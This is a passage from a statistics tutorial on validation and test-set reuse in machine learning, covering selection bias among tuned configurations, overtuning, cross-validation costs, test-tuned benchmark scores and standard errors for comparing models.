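Most of the optimism comes from the early candidates. The first ten add about one and a half standard deviations, and going from 50 to 1,000 adds only one more.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example that can be used to check the formula. Fifty models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, are scored on 200 cases, and the expected best score is 91.2%. The example is about repeated use of a test set, but the arithmetic is the same for a validation set. The standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14/200}$, or 2.45 percentage points, so the formula gives $86 + 2.25 \times 2.45 = 91.5\%$. The small discrepancy comes from the normal approximation. A model with 86%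 accuracy has less room to score above its average than below it, so its highest scores are slightly lower than the approximation assumes.

### Candidates that share their examples

The 91.2% figure assumes that the fifty models make their mistakes independently, but Baygin and colleagues note that real candidates' scores are usually correlated. Every configuration gets the easy examples right, and nearly all of them get the mislabelled ones wrong. If a validation set happens to contain many hard examples, all the scores fall together and the order stays the same.

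To see how much this helps, split each candidate's noise into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own:

$$X_i = \sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two candidates' scores and the $Z$ terms are independent standard normal variables. The shared part $Z_0$ averages zero and cannot affect which candidate wins. Only the individual parts compete, so the expected optimism shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. (The upper bound still holds, since its derivation never used independence.)

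For classifiers, a researcher can estimate $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ from saved predictions. Let $d$ be the fraction of examples that exactly one of two models gets right. If the models are equally accurate, the difference between their scores on $n$ examples has variance $d/n$, so $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho} = \sqrt{d/2n}$. For two independent models at 86% accuracy, $d$ would be 24%, but it is often far lower for configurations of the same architecture. If $d$ is 6%, the optimism halves, and the best of fifty models should score about 88.8% instead of 91.5%.

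### Inflated scores, wrong configurations and wrong architectures

Selecting on noisy scores can do three kinds of damage, and they need different remedies.

One problem is selection bias, which inflates the winning configuration's validation score. Evaluating the winner on a fresh test set corrects this. In the example of fifty equal models, selection bias is the only problem, because every choice is equally good.

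Two older papers are the usual references for this problem. According to Baygin and colleagues, Varma and Simon showed in 2006 that using the same cross-validation (a way of reusing data for validation, described below) both to choose a model and to estimate its error makes the estimate too optimistic. In 2010, Cawley and Talbot showed that a search can overfit the selection criterion itself, which harms the choice of model as well as the estimate. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) summarise Cawley and Talbot's evidence in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. On synthetic data, validation performance kept improving while test performance got worse. The evidence on real data was weaker. A more flexible version of one method sometimes overfitted the validation data where a simpler version did not.

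Because validation scores are noisy, the researcher may pick the wrong configuration. Suppose one configuration is truly one point more accurate than another, and exactly one of them is correct on 6% of examples. With 200 validation examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the worse configuration scores higher about 28% of the time. With 2,000 examples, it scores higher about 3% of the time.

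Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often accepting any change that raises a model's validation score fails to improve the model on separate data. The changes included new hyperparameters, decision thresholds and ensembles. Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on the separate data. The figure was 38% to 64% for changes with a validation gain of half a point or less, and at most 4% for those with a gain above two points.

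Sunaryono's remedy is to choose a change on one part of the data, judge it on another, and accept it only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed margin. This cut the share of useless changes to 1.7% or less. A margin also rules out some small but real gains, so it is better suited to replacing a working model than to finding the best performance an architecture can reach.

The researcher may also prefer the wrong architecture. Suppose every configuration of two architectures has a true accuracy of 86%, and the researcher evaluates 50 configurations of one and 10 of the other on 200 validation examples, with independent noise in each score. The best validation scores average 91.5% and 89.8%, so noise alone favors the architecture with more candidates. With equal numbers of candidates, noise favors the architecture whose scores vary more. On test data, both winners average 86%.

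Evaluating on test data does not correct a poor choice of configuration. If noise in the validation scores often leads the researcher to choose a mediocre configuration of one architecture and a good configuration of the other, the first will look worse than it would with a better configuration.

### Overtuning

A search can go on improving the validation score while making the selected model worse. Schneider and colleagues call this *overtuning* and define it as follows. A search tries configurations $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ in order. The *incumbent* $\lambda^*_t$ is the configuration with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials. Overtuning at that point is

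$$\mathrm{ot}_t = \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t}\, \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_s),$$

the incumbent's error on new data minus the lowest such error of any incumbent so far. It is zero if the search has never replaced an incumbent with a worse one.

In the first worked example, architecture A had three configurations, A1, A2 and A3, with validation errors of 8.0, 7.4 and 7.9 and test errors of 8.6, 8.3 and 7.4. If the search tries them in that order, A1 is the incumbent until A2 replaces it. Test error falls from 8.6 to 8.3, so there is no overtuning. If the search tries A1, A3, A2, each becomes the incumbent in turn. Test error falls from 8.6 to 7.4 and then rises to 8.3, so overtuning is 0.9 points. The selection gap is 0.9 points in both cases because it compares the winner with every configuration tried, including any that were never the incumbent.

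To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. In the second ordering, this *relative overtuning* is $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$, so the search lost three quarters of its largest improvement. A value above 1 means that the selected configuration has a higher test error than the first.

They computed this for seven published collections of tuning results, most of them on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). The collections used random search or a fixed grid, and each had recorded both validation and test scores. The team left out searches where test performance never improved by more than 0.001 over the starting point, since the ratio is unstable there. That removed about 38.5% of the searches. Among the rest:

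- About 60% had no overtuning.
- About 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1.
- About 10% had relative overtuning above 1.

The 10% excludes some searches, including those where the starting configuration was already the best on test data and any change of incumbent could only hurt. The rate also varied a lot between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their searches and severe cases in over 15%.

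The team studied what makes overtuning more likely using a collection of 14,400 searches, each of 500 random configurations. The searches covered four learning algorithms, three metrics, four validation schemes and datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off about three quarters of the way through the search. More validation data and more data overall made it less likely. Repeated cross-validation lowered the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single validation set, and having 5,000 examples instead of 500 lowered them by 47%. When overtuning occurred, it was less than half as large with log loss, which scores predicted probabilities, as with accuracy.

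Other remedies did less, though stopping the search early helped a little. Drawing a new validation split for every configuration helped with a single validation set and one particular metric, but slightly increased overtuning overall. Schneider and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lévesque, in which setting aside extra data for the final choice hurt performance because it left less data for the search.

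The results differ by architecture. In this collection, the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost overtuned more often than a small neural network. (*Boosted trees* add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.) But the neural network had the largest selection gap. Both can be true because a network's best configuration may never have the best validation score. It then never becomes the incumbent, so missing it doesn't count as overtuning. In two of the other collections, neural networks overtuned more than boosted trees.

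### Holdout, cross-validation and their costs

The simplest scheme, *holdout* validation, trains each configuration once and scores it on one fixed validation set. This takes little compute, but on small datasets the score is based on few examples. Baygin and colleagues constructed a dataset of 120 cases and held out 15%, which left 18 cases for scoring. Over 20 splits, the same model's accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%.

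In *k-fold cross-validation*, the researcher divides the data into $k$ equal parts, trains $k$ models that each leave out a different part, and scores each model on the part it did not see, so every example is used for validation once. With 1,000 examples and an accuracy of 86%, the accuracy estimate from a 20% holdout has a standard deviation of 2.45 points. Scoring all 1,000 examples reduces it to about 1.1, and the expected optimism of the best of fifty independent candidates falls from 5.5 points to about 2.5. The cross-validation figures are approximate because the $k$ models share most of their training data.

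*Repeated cross-validation* repeats the procedure with different splits of the data and averages the results. This adds no new examples, but it reduces the influence of any particular split. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, uses five repeats of five-fold cross-validation on datasets with fewer than 500 training examples and eight-fold cross-validation on larger ones. It compared the two schemes by running four models on some of the smallest datasets. The repeated scheme gave better test results for every model, with the largest gain for RealMLP, a neural network. The order of the models barely changed (Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.93 between the two rankings).

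*Nested cross-validation* runs one cross-validation inside another. The outer loop holds out each fold in turn as a test set. The inner loop runs the whole search on the remaining data, using its own folds to choose a configuration. The researcher then trains that configuration on all the remaining data and scores it once on the held-out fold. The chosen configuration may differ between outer folds, so the average score measures the search procedure rather than any single configuration.

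Nested cross-validation provides an error estimate that the search could not influence, though it does not help the search choose better than ordinary cross-validation would. Baygin and colleagues show why such an estimate matters with a constructed dataset of 60 cases, random labels and 10,000 random features, where no model can do better than guess. Accuracy is 93.3% if the researcher picks the most promising features using all the labels and then cross-validates, but 51.7% if feature selection and tuning happen inside the inner loop.

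The cost in trained models, for a search over 20 configurations, is:

| Scheme | Models to train | With 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | one per configuration | 20 |
| Five-fold | five per configuration | 100 |
| Five-fold, repeated five times | 25 per configuration | 500 |
| Nested, ten outer and five inner folds | ten searches plus ten final fits | 1,010 |

The number of fits grows quickly with the number of configurations. Under the nested scheme, a full grid of five hyperparameters with four values each has 1,024 configurations and needs 51,210 fits, while random search with 100 configurations needs 5,010. A researcher with a large dataset and models that take a lot of compute to train can reasonably use one validation set and one untouched test set, and Baygin and colleagues say that nesting adds little in that case.

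The standard benchmark protocol is nested validation with a single outer split. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark of tabular models, scores each configuration with eight inner folds and repeats this over 30 outer splits on smaller datasets and 9 on larger ones. Evaluating 201 configurations of one model on one small dataset therefore takes 48,240 fits. The whole benchmark took about 15 years of computing time.

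### Refitting and choosing checkpoints

Cross-validation ends with a winning configuration and $k$ models trained on slightly different data. The researcher can discard the models and retrain the winning configuration on all the data, as many do after a holdout search. The new model has no validation score of its own, so estimating its error requires the outer test results or a test set. The researcher can also keep all $k$ models and average their predictions. This *cross-validation ensemble* needs no extra training but takes $k$ times as much computation for each prediction.

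Refitting is awkward for models that use validation data to decide when to stop training. Researchers often save a checkpoint of a neural network after every pass over the data and keep the one with the best validation score. With boosted trees, they have to decide how many trees to add. If the final fit uses all the data, none is left for choosing a stopping point, so researchers have to reuse one from the earlier runs. Averaging the fold models avoids this problem because each has its own held-out data.

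Choosing a checkpoint is another selection on noisy scores. A search with 100 configurations and 50 checkpoints each compares 5,000 models. The best validation score is expected to be much less optimistic than it would be with 5,000 independent candidates, because neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same predictions. Still, two architectures with equal numbers of configurations can have very different numbers of checkpoints, so their scores can be optimistic by different amounts. Using separate validation data for stopping and for choosing the configuration, as one of the main tabular benchmarks did, guards against this but leaves less data for training.

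### Neural networks and boosted trees under different validation schemes

Researchers have argued for years about whether neural networks or boosted trees are better on tabular data. TabZilla compared them on at least 176 datasets, using holdout validation and at most 30 configurations per model, and later papers used its published tuning results as baselines. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) revisited the 36 datasets in TabZilla's "hard" subset. It tuned XGBoost and a plain feed-forward neural network (an MLP) with 100 trials each, once with the original holdout sets and once with five-fold cross-validation, then ranked these versions alongside the original results.

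| Protocol | XGBoost: average rank (log loss) | MLP: average rank (log loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabZilla results | 5.56 (0.39) | 10.79 (0.96) |
| 100 trials, holdout | 4.13 (0.36) | 6.09 (0.40) |
| 100 trials, five-fold | 1.77 (0.34) | 2.10 (0.34) |

XGBoost has the better average rank in every row, but its lead shrinks from more than five ranks to a third of a rank. With more trials and five-fold selection, the MLP had a better average rank than every model in the original study, though a reader of the original table would have concluded that it was not worth trying.

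On individual datasets the order can reverse. These are test log losses (lower is better) on four of the smaller ones:

| Dataset | Holdout: XGBoost | Holdout: MLP | Five-fold: XGBoost | Five-fold: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| audiology | 0.804 | 0.994 | 0.672 | 0.469 |
| heart-h | 0.449 | 0.523 | 0.416 | 0.376 |
| colic | 0.369 | 0.599 | 0.333 | 0.381 |
| credit-approval | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.309 | 0.330 |

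The MLP overtakes XGBoost on the first two datasets, closes most of the gap on the third and loses its small lead on the fourth. The results vary a lot between test splits, so any single reversal may be due to chance, and the average ranks are better evidence.

Holdout validation probably did worse for the MLP partly because it chose bad configurations, but the five-fold version also averaged the predictions of five models, while the holdout version used one. Averaging tends to help most when separately trained models make different mistakes, as neural networks often do. To separate the two effects, a researcher could choose a configuration with holdout validation, train it once on each of the five training splits and average the five models' predictions. Any remaining advantage of five-fold selection would then come from choosing better configurations.

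Tschalzev and colleagues also rechecked TabZilla's conclusions about when each kind of model does well. In the original results for the 36 datasets, the gap between the best neural network and the best tree model correlated at 0.73 with the ratio of dataset size to number of features. With 100 tuning trials, the correlation was −0.06 under holdout selection and −0.02 under five-fold selection. Three other strong patterns weakened in the same way. Nearly all of the change comes from the extra tuning, since the patterns had already disappeared under holdout selection.

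*TabArena* compares 16 models on 51 datasets. Erickson and colleagues found that holdout validation greatly understated every model's performance compared with cross-validation and biased the ranking towards models that already use ensembling. Averaging is again the likely reason. Their cross-validation protocol averages the predictions of eight models, one per fold, which helps less if a model already averages many predictors internally. TabM, for example, is a neural network that trains many predictors at once and shares most of their parameters. It still averages these predictors under holdout, whereas an ordinary network does no averaging without the folds.

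They also compared keeping the single best configuration with combining several configurations in a weighted average. Both versions use cross-validation. The ratings below are on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a head-to-head comparison:

| Model | Best configuration | Several configurations combined |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1475 | 1489 |
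| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1450 | 1532 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1409 | 1446 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1455 | 1552 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1349 | 1569 |

CatBoost leads if each model must use one configuration, and RealMLP leads if models may combine several. The scores are uncertain by about 25 points either way, so the order of the top three in the last column is not settled, but RealMLP's gain of 220 points is much larger than that uncertainty. The combined RealMLP takes about 10 seconds to predict a thousand rows, compared with 0.08 seconds for the single best CatBoost, so someone who needs fast predictions has good reason to prefer the first column.

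The newer results in *Beyond IID* are more favourable to neural networks. Across 142 datasets, RealMLP had a slightly lower average normalised error than CatBoost (0.166 against 0.174) when each model used a single configuration chosen from only 25 random ones. Combining configurations widened the gap (0.121 against 0.167). RealMLP also ranked first on datasets with more than 10,000 training rows, while CatBoost ranked first on datasets where some columns had many distinct categories. On datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows, both did worse than *tabular foundation models*, which are networks already trained on many other tables. They take the new training set as input and need no tuning.

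## Choosing configurations on the test set

The protocols in the last section all end with a test set that the search never used. On some of the most popular benchmarks, researchers cannot score such a set themselves. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a group of English language tasks, each have training, validation and test splits, but the organisers withhold the test labels. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the validation split, whose labels are public. Many also use that split to choose the model, so the published score is test-tuned even though the split is called "validation".

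Fregonara and colleagues found this practice in the code and papers of several influential models. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, measures validation accuracy after every pass over the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The published code for the image models DeiT, BEiT and MAE labels the validation split "test" in its output. The paper on the language model BERT describes an exhaustive search for the model that did best on the GLUE validation split. On the smaller tasks, training was restarted several times and the best run was kept. The paper on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reports validation scores for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that same split.

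Researchers can choose configurations on the test set without bad intent. A researcher who selects on held-out training data instead has to compete with teams that tuned their published scores on the split they report. Fregonara and colleagues suspect that researchers accept the practice because they assume test-tuned models can be compared fairly with each other.

When test labels are public, anyone can tune on them. The Therapeutics Data Commons hosts 22 leaderboards for predicting how the body absorbs, processes and reacts to drug molecules, all with open test sets. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose their own models' input features and hyperparameters on the test data, and both their scores and their leaderboard positions rose substantially. Their audit doesn't show how common this kind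 of tuning is among other entrants. They could reproduce the reported results of only three of the ten top-ranked models they examined, but the rest failed for various reasons, including missing code, software that wouldn't run and test data leaking into training.

### Tuning one architecture on test data, or all of them

To measure the effect, Fregonara and colleagues used five benchmarks with eight architectures each. The two image benchmarks were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST-1D (a simplified version of a handwritten-digit benchmark). The other three were the GLUE tasks RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical).

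Each run used a new training set drawn from the pool of examples, with the remaining examples split equally between validation and test. Each run trained 30 random configurations, then selected one of the 30 models by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. The selection gap is the difference between the two selected models' test scores in a run. With 30 runs for each architecture, training the 36,000 models took about 8,000 GPU hours.

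| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gain from test tuning, in points (range over architectures) | Models that overtake a rival when only they are test-tuned | Models that overtake a rival when all are test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.18) | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 (0.2 to 0.9) | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
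| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.6) | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.8) | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The gain is largest where the test set is smallest, as expected if test tuning mostly exploits noise. It is zero whenever the two rules pick the same model, which happened in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs but only about one in eight MRPC runs.

When only one architecture was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one other architecture. On RTE, for example, the language model RoBERTa averaged 73.6% and a small version of DeBERTa 73.1% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning only DeBERTa on the test set raised it to 74.7%, about a point above RoBERTa. Tuning RoBERTa on the test set as well raised it to 74.9% and restored the original order.

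When the researchers tuned every architecture on the test set, only 2 of the 40 overtook a rival. Both swaps were between adjacent architectures in the ranking, with average scores at most 0.3 points apart, and the top architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks. The swaps may not be due to test tuning, since an average of 2.7 of the 40 architectures overtook a rival when the researchers kept validation tuning and only resampled their 30 runs.

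These rankings use averages over 30 runs, more than most papers have. Within a single run, test-tuning all eight architectures reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. But the rankings from two separate validation-tuned runs differed on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs, so a single run did not rank the architectures reliably under either rule.

Fregonara and colleagues also point out that the average gain was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of the 40 cases. The gain can still matter, because averaging over more runs reduces the noise but not the gain from test tuning. A gain of half a standard deviation could easily decide a one-sided comparison over 30 runs.

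To check whether test tuning produced worse models or only inflated their scores, the researchers scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, a difference within the noise. The earlier 0.12-point gain from test tuning had disappeared, but the test-tuned models were just as good. This makes sense because the validation and test sets were the same size, so each was an equally good basis for choosing.

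The study used random search, and choosing each configuration after seeing the previous test scores could overfit the test set more. The budget was 30 configurations, except for one architecture. The team re-ran that one with 100 configurations and a larger test set, and test tuning still raised its score. The CIFAR-10 architectures were so far apart that even one-sided tuning moved only one of them, so that benchmark is weak evidence on whether rankings are robust. The study included no regression tasks and no boosted trees.

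### An automated search that reported its best test score

Software can also hide tuning on the test set. Automated machine-learning systems choose a model and its hyperparameters within a time limit. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, compared their system, Orcetra, with two established ones, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public tabular datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. The researchers then audited their code and concluded that most of this lead was an artifact.

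Orcetra scored every candidate on the test split and reported the highest score. Its competitors chose their models using training data and used the test split only once. Orcetra also checked the elapsed time only between candidates, so a slow model that started at 59 seconds ran until it finished. Orcetra took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and its longest run took 1,351 seconds.

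Zhang and Zhao repeated the comparison on a random sample of 143 datasets. This time Orcetra selected on a validation split, a separate process could stop searches that ran too long, and every system had the same share of the processor cores. Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, while FLAML's was 28.0% and AutoGluon's was 27.3%. Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, a difference that chance could easily produce.

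Two things had changed at once, so the researchers needed a way to separate them. During the new searches they had recorded each candidate's test score as well as its validation score, without letting the search use the test score. For 104 datasets, they could then score the same search in three ways:

| Score reported for Orcetra | Orcetra's win rate |
|---|---|
| Best test score of any candidate | 37.5% |
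| Test score of the candidate with the best validation score | 32.7% |
| The same validation choice, retrained on all the training data | 40.4% |

The first two rows use the same candidates and the same training data, so the difference of 4.8 points comes from the selection rule alone. This is much smaller than the total fall of 25 points, and Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the rest to unequal compute. (The third row shows that retraining on the data set aside for validation was worth more than looking at the test scores.)

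An unplanned comparison in their own records supports the explanation about compute. When they re-ran the 131 regression datasets while the machine was busier, Orcetra's scores were identical on 117 of them, but its wins rose from 70 to 91. The competitors had kept closer to their time limits and so fitted fewer models, while Orcetra took longer.

Still, the size of the compute effect is less certain than the 4.8 points because it was estimated by subtraction. The two figures come from different sets of datasets, and the re-run also trained each candidate on less data. One earlier result doesn't fit well either. In a 30-second comparison that ran one dataset at a time, Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time, but Orcetra still won 78.4% of the datasets. Selection on test data must have contributed to that margin, but an effect of 4.8 points seems too small to explain it.

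The upper bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ from the previous section averaged 1.30 accuracy points across the researchers' classification datasets. The measured bias was 0.27 points, about a fifth of that. One reason is that the candidates shared their test examples, which reduces the optimism as it does on validation data. Another is that the bound measures how far the best test score lies above an average candidate's, while the measured bias is how far it lies above the score of the candidate that validation would have chosen. That candidate is usually a good one, and on two thirds of the datasets its score equaled the best score, so the bias was zero.

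A bias of 0.27 points changed the winner on some datasets because the systems were so close. In the original comparison, Orcetra's median lead over its better competitor was only 0.10 accuracy points. The bias varied widely across datasets, reaching 3.25 points on one. This bias alone cannot explain a lead larger than the bound, but a smaller lead may or may not be real.

### Years of reuse by a whole field

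A single search might try 30 configurations, but researchers have used the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for more than a decade, and each new paper starts from designs that scored well in earlier ones. Some of the apparent progress could come from the field gradually fitting its methods to those images, though two studies from 2019 found little sign of this.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedures to collect 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. For ImageNet they replicated the validation split, because most papers had developed and tested models on it. They then tested published models spanning a decade on both the old and new images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

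A drop in accuracy could mean that the models had adapted to the old images or that the new images were harder. Random sampling could explain a change of only about one point in either direction. Later models had had more chances to adapt to the old test sets, so if adaptation were the cause, their advantage over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images. Instead it grew, with each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. For example, ResNet-152 led the older VGG-19 by 4.1 points on the original ImageNet images and by 5.1 on the new ones.

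The ranking was almost the same on the new images. But on ImageNet, the best model on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best, which had been only 0.4 points behind it, came first.

Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from how the new images were chosen. To build ImageNet, workers looked at grids of candidate photographs and selected those that showed a named object. The fraction of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*, and images with a low frequency tend to be harder for models. Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones on this measure. When they instead took the images with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images.

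Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because each frequency came from only about ten workers and was therefore noisy. New candidates were on average less clear than ImageNet images, so a candidate that matched a clear ImageNet image had often done so by luck. This is the same selection bias, applied to images instead of configurations. When the team showed both sets to 40 workers per image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

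The 3.6 points could still include some effect of reuse. Recht and colleagues note that their test would miss an effect that lowered every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount. Such an effect would inflate published accuracies without changing the models' ranking, as uniform test tuning mostly did in the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues.

Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle allow a cleaner test. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout the competition, and a private part decides the final ranking. The test is cleaner because the two parts usually come from the same random split. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 classification competitions. In most, the scores agreed closely, even with as many as 35,000 submissions. The top tenth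 of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effects were typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

The exceptions were mostly competitions with very little test data or a public part of the test set that was not a random sample. One had only 90 public test examples, and another had about 4,000 that came from seven people. For competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest that 10,000 test examples is a reasonable minimum. They left regression for later work.

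Later researchers have been more concerned about overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes public leaderboards as easy to overfit and shows competitions where public and private scores differed widely. However, its examples include the competitions with the largest average gaps, so they show that the problem exists but give little indication of how often it occurs.

One explanation for why reuse does so little harm is that researchers may respond only to clear improvements. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder that formalizes this by announcing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. This reveals little about the test set, so people can't adapt to it much. Another explanation, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) attributes to Arora and Zhang, is that most successful models are easy to describe to an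 expert who has never seen the benchmark's results. If 50 yes-or-no choices are enough to specify a model, it is one of at most $2^{50}$ candidates that the expert could have listed in advance. Putting $K = 2^{50}$ into the upper bound gives about $8.3\sigma$. For a model with 80% accuracy on 10,000 examples, that is 3.3 percentage points, however many models people tried.

The Ladder argument assumes a single score to beat. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards with several tasks or criteria, where a model can be the best under one weighting and not under another. More submissions then count as improvements, and each one reveals something about the test set. They proved that with a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number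 of criteria also grows, even logarithmically, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions require ten times as many test examples.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random *routers*, programs that send each question to one of two language models, and used the leaderboard's feedback to combine them into a final router. When the leaderboard showed only new best overall scores, the combined router ranked first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 48.5% of trials on average. When the leaderboard also showed task-by-task scores for every router that no earlier one had dominated, this rose to 95.2%. These were deliberate attacks with between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and they don't know how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Still,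 the reassuring evidence from 2019 comes mostly from benchmarks with a single score, and many current leaderboards report several.

### When test tuning changes the winner

As in the first worked example, tuning on the test set changes the order of two architectures only if the trailing architecture's selection gap exceeds the leader's by more than the lead. When both have the same number of configurations, the same test examples and similar noise, their gaps are usually similar, so only architectures that were nearly tied change places.

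Unequal budgets break that symmetry. In the earlier case, one architecture has 50 configurations and the other has 10, all equally accurate. If any two configurations of the same architecture disagree on 6% of examples, the best test score out of 50 will beat the best out of 10 by an average of about 0.4 points with 1,000 test examples and about 0.1 points with 10,000. If the configurations were chosen on validation data instead, neither architecture would have a higher expected test score.

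The most common risky case is probably comparing a new method with numbers copied from earlier papers, which may have chosen configurations by a different rule. If the new method was tuned on validation data and still beats rivals tuned on the test set, the conclusion is safe. If it loses narrowly, or wins narrowly after also being tuned on the test set, the comparison is unclear. The researcher can then save validation and test scores for every configuration and report the new method under both rules, which takes one extra set of predictions per model and no extra training. The test-tuned score can be compared with the older test-tuned scores, and the validation-tuned score estimates the error on new data without the bias from choosing on the test set.

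## Test-set size, random seeds and the smallest difference that can be seen

Tuning every architecture by the same rule removes a bias from the comparison but not the noise. A researcher can estimate the size of that noise before running the full comparison to judge whether a half-point lead would be meaningful.

### The standard error of a test score

If a model has probability $p$ of getting a new example right, and a researcher tests it on $n$ independently drawn examples, the measured accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

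$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The *standard error* of accuracy, and of the error rate, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the model's true accuracy and $n$ is the number of independent test items. At 90% accuracy it is 0.95 points with 1,000 items and 0.30 with 10,000. A measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so a model that is truly 90% accurate will usually score between 88.1% and 91.9% on 1,000 items. For scores that are not just right or wrong, such as squared error, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-item scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

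The formula assumes that the items are independent, but they often aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Allowing for this raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Comparing two models on the same items

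If two models each score 90% on 1,000 test items, each score has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.95^2} = 1.34$ points, which is too large when both models answered the same items.

It is better to compare them item by item. As with two configurations that share a validation set, what matters is the fraction $d$ of items that exactly one model gets right. If the accuracy gap is $\Delta$, its standard error is

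$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With $d$ at 6% and 1,000 items, that is 0.77 points.

Only those 60 items help show which model is better. Suppose A alone is right on 35 of them and B alone on 25, which puts A one point ahead. If the models were equally good, the split would be like 60 tosses of a fair coin, which come out at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. A one-point lead on this test set is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

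To plan a comparison, the researcher also needs its *power*, the probability of detecting a gap that really exists. By the usual convention, a gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting $\Delta = 2.80\sqrt{d/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, d}{\Delta^2}.$$

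For a gap of 0.5 points and $d$ at 6%, this is about 18,800 items. Without pairing it would be about 56,500.

With only 1,000 items, the smallest gap a researcher can reliably detect is 2.2 points. A small test set also exaggerates the gaps that researchers do detect. An observed gap has to exceed 1.5 points to be significant here, so if the true gap is 0.5 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it at least threefold.

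Published tables often contain gaps that fail significance tests. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Four sources of noise

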